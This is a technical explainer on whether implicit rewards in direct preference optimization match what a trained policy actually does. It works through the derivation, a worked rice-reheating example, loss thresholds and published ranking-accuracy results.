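# Do implicit rewards extracted from a policy describe what the policy actually does?

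## What an implicit reward is

An implicit reward scores a language model's response to a prompt by comparing how probable the response is under two models: one trained on human preferences, and a frozen copy from before that training. The score is positive if training made the response more probable and negative if training made it less probable. The idea comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The score requires no further training once the model exists, which makes it an appealing way to grade responses and to describe what the model learned.

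Suppose a user asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to reheat. Answer A advises throwing the rice away because some bacteria survive reheating. Answer B says the rice is fine to reheat as long as it gets steaming hot. Human labellers prefer A, and a developer trains the model on this and similar judgements. The numbers below are invented. Tokens are the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes.

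| | Answer A (preferred) | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 40 | 26 |
| Log-probability before training | −60 | −50 |
| Log-probability after training | −56 | −52 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × the change) | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Log-probability per token after training | −1.4 | −2.0 |

Training moved both answers in the intended direction, and the implicit reward ranks A above B. But the trained model is about 55 times as likely to write B as A, because B was so much more likely before training. Anyone who looked only at the rewards would wrongly conclude that the model now gives the warning.

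### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k}\log \pi(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})$$

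Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. The model $\pi$ is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In this case, the action is a response. The frozen copy is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

These probabilities are tiny. A log-probability of −56 (natural logarithm) is about one chance in $2\times10^{24}$. Almost any particular long response is improbable, so the informative quantities are differences between log-probabilities.

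### Preference pairs, reward models and reinforcement learning

Preference training uses *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which someone has labelled as better. The response labelled better is called the *chosen* response, $y_w$, and the other is the *rejected* response, $y_l$. In the original recipe, a model that has already learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) writes both responses and a person picks one. Most datasets keep only one rater's choice or the majority's, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, so a pair usually doesn't show how close the choice was.

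To turn such choices into numbers, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

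If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 percent chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 percent chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

The older route from here to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it takes two stages. The developer first trains an *explicit reward model*, usually a language model with an added linear layer that outputs a single score. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Then the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

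$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could move towards responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

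### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from this same objective and removes the need for the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues first solve for the best possible policy. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

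The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$ and divided by $Z(x)$. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

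The next step runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is a nuisance, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their rewards. The term cancels. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two models' probabilities:

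$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the *reward margin*, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. In the rice example the margin has reached 0.6 and the loss has fallen to 0.44.

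For each pair, a training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently orders wrongly. Both responses can still become less probable. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the margin also grows when both probabilities fall but the rejected response's falls faster.

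The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes implicit rewards in a few lines of code from four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each model. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write the reward as a sum of log-ratios, one for each token of the response, and use these terms to see which tokens contributed to it.

### What the derivation guarantees

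If a policy maximizes the penalized objective for some reward, its implicit reward equals that reward up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that differs from it only by a function of the prompt.

In one sense, this guarantee is nearly trivial, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Inserting that reward into the formula for the optimum returns the same policy, with $Z(x)=1$. This holds even for a model ten steps into training or a badly trained one. To recover the reward behind the human labels, training would have to reach the optimum on data that reflect the true preference probabilities, and Chen and colleagues found that actual runs end far from that optimum.

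The algebra also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, which a network with a finite number of parameters cannot do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which this limitation alone makes the policy worse. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, and increasing it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses. To fit them, DPO increases the parameter, so the implicit reward ranks the first response above the second, even though the second is the best of the three. The policy's average true reward falls below that of the reference model. This happens even with unlimited data and no labeling errors. Language models have vastly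 more parameters, but also vastly more possible responses, so the example proves that the failure can happen but gives no estimate of how often it does.

The guarantee also doesn't cover comparisons across prompts, because the implicit reward leaves out $\beta\log Z(x)$. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that $Z(x)$ depends only on how rewards are distributed among the reference model's responses to the prompt. An implicit reward therefore scores a response relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompt. A mediocre answer to a prompt that the reference model handled badly can outscore an excellent answer to one that it handled well. Explicit reward models have a similar problem, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry training loss.

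An implicit reward also depends on the reference model, so its value is not well defined unless that model is specified. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains one model through several rounds of DPO, each using the previous round's result as its reference. To compare checkpoints, the study measures all of them against a single fixed reference, because otherwise the reward margins would be on different scales.

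### Three meanings of "what the policy does"

Whether the implicit reward describes the policy's behaviour depends on what counts as behaviour, and researchers have measured at least three things.

What a policy does can mean which of two given responses it makes more probable. The *likelihood margin* measures this as the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs on which this margin is positive, though Chen and colleagues also count a tie as correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the textbook's code reports reward accuracy as "accuracy" during DPO training. On the rice question, the model is right by reward accuracy and wrong by ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in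 practice because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

Conventions for scoring ties differ. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a tie half credit, while the textbook's code gives it none. The difference hardly matters after training, but before the first step every pair is a tie, so the model scores 50 percent under the first rule and zero under the second.

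Another meaning is which response the policy makes more probable *per token*. Each added token multiplies the total probability by a number below one, so long responses have low total probabilities almost regardless of quality, and chosen responses tend to be longer. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens gives the *length-normalized likelihood*. This reverses the ranking on the rice question, with answer A at −1.4 per token and B at −2.0. However, Chen and colleagues observe that no one knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood, so a ranking based on it has no clear connection to the text that users see.

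The last is what the policy writes when someone samples from it. The two rice answers barely matter here, because the model will almost certainly produce neither word for word. The usual measure is the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge, human or machine, prefers the policy's sampled response to a baseline's. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 was the judge and preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time.

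Win rates depend on the judge and on the judge's instructions. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, GPT-4 favoured DPO in 47 percent of cases under a simple prompt and in 54 percent under a prompt that also asked about concision. Human raters favoured it in 58 percent. Some later win rates are adjusted for judges' preferences. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), for instance, reports a win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 that controls for the length of the responses.

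A model can rank given responses well and still be unable to write a good one. Razin and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of routes through a graph, where the chosen route was a Hamiltonian cycle (a closed tour that visits every point exactly once) and the rejected one was not. On new graphs, its implicit reward was higher for the valid tour 99.3 percent of the time, but the model never produced a correct tour when asked to write one itself.

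### Where DPO-type training is in use

DPO is still a common stage in the training of openly documented models. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main components of current recipes. The Arabic-centred models in *Jais 2* (2026), the models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and those in *Olmo 3* (2025) were all trained with DPO. For Olmo 3, the developers deliberately paired good responses with much worse ones.

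Several developers now prefer an online version, in which the current policy writes the responses for each new batch and a judge or reward model picks a better and a worse one. These responses are *on-policy*, while responses from a fixed dataset or another model are *off-policy*. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral applies online DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and in its reasoning models also after reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from Swiss public institutions. The developers used only online DPO on the smaller model. On the larger one, online DPO alone led to short, brittle responses, so they added a round of training on fixed pairs before it.

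The Apertus settings also show that $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing whether the log-ratios are length-normalized. The online runs used 0.1. The round on fixed pairs used 25 with length-normalized log-ratios, which for a 250-token response is equivalent to 25/250 = 0.1 without normalization.

Not all developers include such a stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It is harder to tell how common DPO is among the most capable models because, as Xu and colleagues note, those models are available only through proprietary interfaces.

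## Why the reward ranking and the likelihood ranking can differ

The reward and the likelihood rank the rice answers differently because the reference model already gave answer B a higher probability than the other answer. The *reference margin* measures this difference as the reference model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For the rice pair, it is −60 − (−50) = −10.

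Let $\Delta_\pi$ be the likelihood margin, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the reference margin and $m$ the reward margin. Writing out the implicit rewards and grouping the terms by model gives $m=\beta(\Delta_\pi-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, and therefore

$$\Delta_\pi=\frac{m}{\beta}+\Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

The likelihood margin is the reward margin divided by $\beta$, plus the reference margin. This identity needs no assumptions about the raters, the data or the quality of the training. It holds at every training step and for any pair of responses, including pairs the model never trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the same relation in terms of odds, where the quantity inside DPO's $\sigma$ is, apart from the factor $\beta$, the policy's log-odds minus the reference model's.

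The term $m/\beta$, here called the gain, is how far training has moved the pair. The rice pair's gain is 6. The table shows this pair over a longer training run with $\beta=0.1$.

| Gain | Reward margin | DPO loss | Likelihood margin | Which answer is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −10 | B, about 22,000 times |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | −4 | B, about 55 times |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0 | Neither |
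| 15 | 1.5 | 0.20 | +5 | A, about 150 times |

The reward ranks A first as soon as the gain is above zero. The likelihood does so only once the gain passes 10.

### The zone of disagreement

By the identity, the reward ranks a pair correctly and the likelihood ranks it wrongly exactly when

$$\Delta_{\text{ref}}<\Delta_\pi<0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad 0<\frac{m}{\beta}<-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

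The two rankings differ when training has moved the pair in the right direction, but by less than the reference model's initial error. For the rice pair, this happens at any gain between 0 and 10.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the reference model had a margin of +10 in favour of answer A, and training on other questions reduced that margin by 6. The reward margin would be −0.6 and the loss about 1.04, higher than at the start. The pair would count as an error in reward accuracy, but the likelihood margin would be +4, and the policy would still be about 55 times as likely to give the warning as the other answer. This happens when $0<\Delta_\pi<\Delta_{\text{ref}}$.

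The two rankings disagree only when the reference model gives one response a higher probability and training shifts the margin toward the other, but by too little to reverse the order. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the rankings always agree. If its margins are large compared with the shifts training can produce, the likelihood ranking stays mostly the same as the reference model's.

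Reference margins are often large, because log-probabilities add up over every token and the two responses may differ greatly in length. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, found that the margins had a standard deviation of 46.69 for the openly available chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At $\beta=0.1$, overcoming a deficit of that size requires a reward margin of 4.7. In the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 4.7 means that 99 percent of raters prefer the chosen response.

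Chen and colleagues give an extreme example from a public dataset of assistant conversations. A user has been asking about VPN services and says they will check one on a review site. The chosen reply is a long paragraph on how to compare such services, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference margin is −457.6 nats. Much of that margin has nothing to do with quality, since almost any specific paragraph is less probable than a stock phrase.

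The value of $\beta$ doesn't change the sign of the reward margin, so it doesn't affect whether a given policy and reference model disagree about a pair. But anyone who has only the reward margin needs $\beta$ to work out the gain. A margin of 0.6 is a gain of 6 at $\beta=0.1$ and a gain of 60 at $\beta=0.01$, and the larger gain would be several times what is needed to put the rice answers in the right order.

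### How low the loss must fall

Developers usually watch the loss during training, so it is useful to know what loss guarantees a correct likelihood ranking. Chen and colleagues answer this in their Theorem 4.1. Let $c=-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's error on the pair, which is 10 for the rice answers. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

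Substituting $c$ into the loss gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\pi+c)\big)$. Because $-\log\sigma(z)$ decreases as $z$ increases, the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ exactly when $\beta(\Delta_\pi+c)\ge\beta c$. This simplifies to $\Delta_\pi\ge0$, which is the definition of a correct ranking, with ties counted as correct.

The loss on the rice pair is 0.44, which is above the threshold of $-\log\sigma(1)$, about 0.31, so the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly. On a pair with $c=5$, where the threshold is 0.47, the same loss would mean a correct ranking. So the loss on a pair doesn't determine how the policy ranks it, and the average loss over a dataset is even less informative.

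When the error $c$ is large, the threshold shrinks almost exponentially as $c$ grows. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.0067 for $c=50$ and 0.000045 for $c=100$. For the VPN pair it would be about $10^{-20}$. Chen and colleagues' trained models had an average loss of 3.05 on that pair, well above the starting loss of 0.69 that all pairs share.

These thresholds can mislead when $\beta$ changes. The policy must gain 10 in log-probability on the rice pair whatever the value of $\beta$, but at a lower $\beta$ the same gain reduces the loss by less. At $\beta=0.01$, the loss has to fall only from 0.693 to 0.644, which makes the change look easier than it is.

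Chen and colleagues' Proposition 2.6 states that if the reference model ranks the pair correctly, any loss of 0.6 or less guarantees that the policy does too. A loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ means that the reward margin is positive, so the policy's likelihood margin is larger than the reference model's, which is at least zero. Any cutoff below $\log 2$ would therefore work equally well. Chen and colleagues call the result a sanity check because real reference models misrank many pairs.

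Theorem 4.1 specifies the target but not whether training can reach it, which depends partly on the size of each update. DPO weights a pair's contribution to the gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.5 and falls as the reward margin $m$ grows, whatever the likelihood margin is. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this *premature satisfaction*. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin has reached −1. The weight has already dropped to 0.12, although the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one.

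How much this matters depends on $\beta c$. When the rice pair reaches a tie, its weight is 0.27, more than half its starting value. A pair with $c=50$ would have a weight of only 0.0067 at that point. The gradient never reaches zero, and nothing special happens to it at the tie, so Yang and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe policies as trapped in this region. But a training run of ordinary length may well end before a pair reaches the tie, and Chen and colleagues found that few misranked pairs became correctly ranked before the model began to overfit. The weighting also has a purpose, since in the original experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without it could make the model degenerate.

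### A perfectly trained policy can rank the pair wrongly

Even after perfect training, the implicit reward and the likelihood can rank a pair differently, so the remaining errors are not necessarily due to incomplete training.

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, and the training labels occur in that proportion. The expected loss on the pair is then

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(m)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$$

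Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-\alpha$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=\alpha$. This means that the best reward margin is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and going beyond it increases the loss, because some of the labels favour the other response. Inserting this margin into the identity and taking exponentials gives Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

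The optimal policy's odds of producing answer A over answer B are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on rater agreement and $\beta$. If 70 percent of raters prefer A, the optimal reward margin is 0.847, which at $\beta=0.1$ adds 8.47 to the log-likelihood margin. If the reference model's margin is −10, the optimal policy's margin is −1.53. Its implicit reward matches the raters' preferences exactly, but it is still about 4.6 times as likely to produce B as A.

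The same formula holds for RLHF with a perfect reward model and the same $\beta$. Both methods balance reward against distance from the reference model, and a 70 percent majority isn't large enough to move this pair's likelihoods any further from the reference.

The table gives the perfect policy's likelihood margin on the rice pair for other levels of agreement and other values of $\beta$.

| Raters preferring A | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ |
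|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +30.5 | −5.9 | −9.6 |
| 70% | +74.7 | −1.5 | −9.2 |
| 80% | +128.6 | +3.9 | −8.6 |
| 95% | +284.4 | +19.4 | −7.1 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the likelihood ranking becomes correct once more than $\sigma(\beta c)=73.1$ percent of raters prefer A. The threshold is 52.5 percent at $\beta=0.01$ and more than 99.99 percent at $\beta=1$. A low $\beta$ therefore corrects the ranking with a smaller majority, but it also lets the policy move further from the reference model. Some of the resulting optimal margins are so large that the policy would practically never write the rejected answer.

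Another preference loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), can produce the same outcome. It penalizes the squared difference between the gain and a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant set by the developer. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model's error exceeds the target, a pair with zero loss is always ranked wrongly. With a target of 5, the rice pair would end at a likelihood margin of −5 and stay there.

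Applying Theorem 3.1 to every pair in a dataset gives the *idealized ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs that a perfectly trained policy would rank correctly. This is a fairer standard than 100 percent for judging a real model. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly stay correct, because the gain is positive whenever a majority prefers the chosen response, so the idealized accuracy is never below the reference model's ranking accuracy. It approaches that floor as $\beta$ increases and 100 percent as $\beta$ falls towards zero.

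Computing the idealized accuracy requires the raters' individual votes, so Chen and colleagues used a dataset with four votes per pair. They treated unanimous votes as about 99.9 percent agreement to avoid dividing by zero. Four votes estimate $\alpha$ only roughly. If 70 percent of raters would prefer the chosen response, all four will still pick it about a quarter of the time. The formula then gives a gain of about 69 at $\beta=0.1$ instead of the correct 8.47, which inflates the idealized accuracy.

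Some of the published values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. For the chat model Zephyr-7B-DPO, Chen and colleagues report an idealized accuracy of at least 90 percent for every $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. At $\beta=10$, even a unanimous vote adds only 0.69 to the likelihood margin. The supervised model that Zephyr started from ranks about 42 percent of the pairs correctly, so reaching 90 percent would require it to misrank nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.69. That is implausible for log-probabilities of whole responses. The concept is sound, but the reported shortfall at high $\beta$ deserves caution.

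### Whether DPO and RLHF diverge in the zone

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same algebra. They argue that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF rests on an unstated assumption: that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. With $\Delta r$ for the true reward difference between the two responses, the assumption fails when

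$$\Delta_{\text{ref}}\le-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

This is the condition under which the perfect policy of Theorem 3.1 fails to favour the chosen response, because $\Delta r$ equals $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ in the Bradley-Terry model. The rice pair with 70 percent agreement meets it. Yang and colleagues call the zone of disagreement the "undesirable solution space". They prove that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the assumption holds for every pair in the data.

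In their appendix, they accept that the substitution DPO relies on is valid whether or not the assumption holds. They say the divergence arises because RLHF reaches its optimum at a finite likelihood margin, which may be negative, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin goes to infinity. That is correct if every label on a pair favors the same response, but it is equally correct for pairs that satisfy the assumption. For example, with a reference margin of +10 and 70 percent agreement, RLHF would settle at a margin of 18.47, while DPO on one-sided labels would still push the margin towards infinity. Their proof that the assumption is necessary consists of moving the RLHF-optimal policy slightly further towards the chosen response and observing that the loss drops, which works for any pair.

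Labels in both directions, in the right proportions, keep DPO's optimum finite. DPO and RLHF then share the optimum in Theorem 3.1, however badly the reference model ranks the pair. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a compatible result for raters with differing preferences. It finds that the DPO and RLHF policies coincide when both methods use the same penalty strength, whatever the reference margin. One-sided labels cause the same problem for an explicit reward model, because its training loss has the same form and also has no finite minimum on such a pair.

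The condition identifies the pairs that even an ideal policy would misrank, not where DPO and RLHF differ. The concern about margins growing without limit still matters in practice, since most preference datasets have a single label per pair.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the assumption fails on 45.5 percent of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The estimate depends on the scale of the rewards. The average value of $\Delta r/\beta$ was 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02 and raters who split 50.5 to 49.5. With differences that small, the failure rate is close to the share of pairs with a negative reference margin. Stronger preferences would lower it, though perhaps not by much. If the reference margins are normally distributed with the reported spread, and 70 percent of raters agreed on every pair, the assumption would still fail on roughly 39 percent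 of pairs. A better reference model may not help much either. Yuan and colleagues tried one that had already been through preference training, and about 45 percent of its reference margins were negative.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data to make it worse. The failure rate rose to 52.9, 56.8 and 60.0 percent, respectively. They then ran DPO on the remaining pairs and tracked how many were in the zone. No pairs were in the zone at the start, when the policy still equalled the reference model. The share rose as misranked pairs began to move in the right direction, then fell as some of them crossed zero. Many others stayed just short of zero.

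### Change and end point

The implicit reward measures how training changed the probability of a response, while the likelihood is the response's probability after training. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and the paper *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also explain DPO in terms of change relative to the reference model.

Changing the reference model can reverse the reward ranking without changing the policy or the text it writes. The trained rice policy has a likelihood margin of −4. Its reward margin is +0.6, in favour of the warning, when measured against the model it started from. If the reference were another model with a margin of +2, the reward margin would be 0.1 × (−4 − 2) = −0.6, in favour of reheating.

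A high reward for a response is therefore weak evidence that the policy is likely to produce it. Anyone who has computed the reward margin can check the likelihood ranking without running the models again, because the four log-probabilities in the reward margin include the two in the likelihood margin.

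## How often the two rankings disagree in trained models

Measuring disagreement directly takes both margins for every preference pair and a count of the pairs on which their signs differ. Few studies have published such a count. Most of the evidence is ranking accuracy on its own, which says little about disagreement unless reward accuracy on the same pairs accompanies it. Suppose a model has reward accuracy $a$ and ranking accuracy $b$ on the same pairs, with no ties. The share $d$ of pairs on which its two rankings disagree must then satisfy

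$$|a-b|\;\le\; d\;\le\;\min(a+b,\;2-a-b)$$

If the implicit reward ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly and the policy's likelihoods rank 45 percent correctly, the two rankings disagree on at least 25 percent of pairs and at most 85 percent. The share is lowest when the same ranking is right on every pair where they disagree, which in this example would be the reward's.

### Ranking accuracy in released models

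In the founding study, from 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of openly available models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 randomly sampled examples from each. Some of the models had only been pretrained or supervised fine-tuned. Four had also gone through preference training: Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B with DPO, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with RLHF. The researchers computed the total log-probability of each response and its log-probability per token.

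The datasets differ in who judged the responses. AlpacaFarm has four human votes per pair. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, crowdworkers compared responses from Anthropic's own models. Stanford Human Preferences uses Reddit votes, labeling a comment as better if it appeared later than another but collected more upvotes. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the responses.

The table shows results on AlpacaFarm, excluding pairs on which the raters split evenly. The "ideal" columns give the median idealized ranking accuracy (the accuracy of a perfectly trained policy) over five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10.

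| Model | By total log-probability | Ideal | Per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

The gaps between actual and ideal accuracy range from 19 points (Gemma, per token) to 59 points (Llama, by total). The Gemma row may mix up two models' scores. In the study's detailed results, the base Gemma model scored 54 and 40 percent, while the instruction-tuned one scored 56 and 39 percent. Using the instruction-tuned scores, the smallest gap would be 17 points.

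The ideal values deserve less weight than the measured ones, partly because of the problems with few votes and high $\beta$. The per-token ideals are also doubtful because Chen and colleagues put per-token reference likelihoods into a formula derived for whole responses. The formula then adds a whole response's gain to a margin measured per token, so the result isn't the per-token accuracy of the optimal policy.

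Comparing the same model before and after DPO avoids these difficulties. Chen and colleagues also scored the supervised model that Zephyr started from.

| Dataset | Total, before DPO | Total, after | Per token, before | Per token, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, test | 46.2% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Synthetic instructions | 78.9% | 79.6% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Reddit preferences, test | 23.5% | 23.4% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
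| AlpacaFarm | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |

Across all six datasets, DPO changed accuracy by total log-probability by at most 0.7 points for Zephyr and 0.6 for Tulu, and per-token accuracy by at most 1.4. With a sample of 1,000, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so changes this small could be noise.

These results don't show that the implicit reward was right where the likelihood was wrong. Zephyr's preference training used UltraFeedback, which didn't teach it what Reddit users upvote. The reward could easily be wrong on a Reddit pair too, and then the two rankings would agree. Low ranking accuracy is evidence of disagreement only where there is reason to think reward accuracy is higher.

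On UltraFeedback, chance is about 4.2 percent rather than 50. Each prompt has four responses, which can be ordered in 24 ways, and Chen and colleagues count an example as correct only if the policy's likelihoods put all four in the right order. Zephyr went from 1.5 to 1.8 percent by total likelihood and from 2.7 to 3.5 percent per token. Every model in the detailed results scored below chance on both scales. The same rule applies to the Stack Exchange data, where some questions have more than two answers, so Zephyr's 22 percent there can't be compared with a 50 percent baseline either. The study's often-repeated summary, that most preference-tuned models score below 60 percent on common datasets, covers datasets with very different chance levels.

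### Following individual pairs through training

Overall accuracy could stay stable while many pairs changed order, if about as many moved into the right order as out of it. To check for this, Chen and colleagues trained their own models with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, and ran supervised fine-tuning on every model first. They searched over values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 for the two smaller models and used 0.1 for Llama. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five passes over the data and Llama for one. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first pass and overfitted after that.

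The researchers then sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the likelihood ranking was right before DPO and whether it was right at each later step. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10 percent of the initially misranked pairs had flipped to the right order by the point of lowest validation loss. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting began. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling and the reward margin kept growing on average in every group except the pairs that started in the right order and became misranked.

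We can infer more about disagreement from this sorting than the study makes explicit. If a pair's order changes, the identity that links the two margins implies that its reward margin must favour the new order.

| Likelihood ranking before DPO | After DPO | Reward margin | Do the two rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Positive | Yes, both are right |
| Right | Wrong | Negative | Yes, both are wrong |
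| Wrong | Wrong | Either sign | Only if the margin is negative |
| Right | Right | Either sign | Only if the margin is positive |

The reward and the likelihood can therefore disagree only on pairs that did not flip, and there are more of these pairs when flips are rarer.

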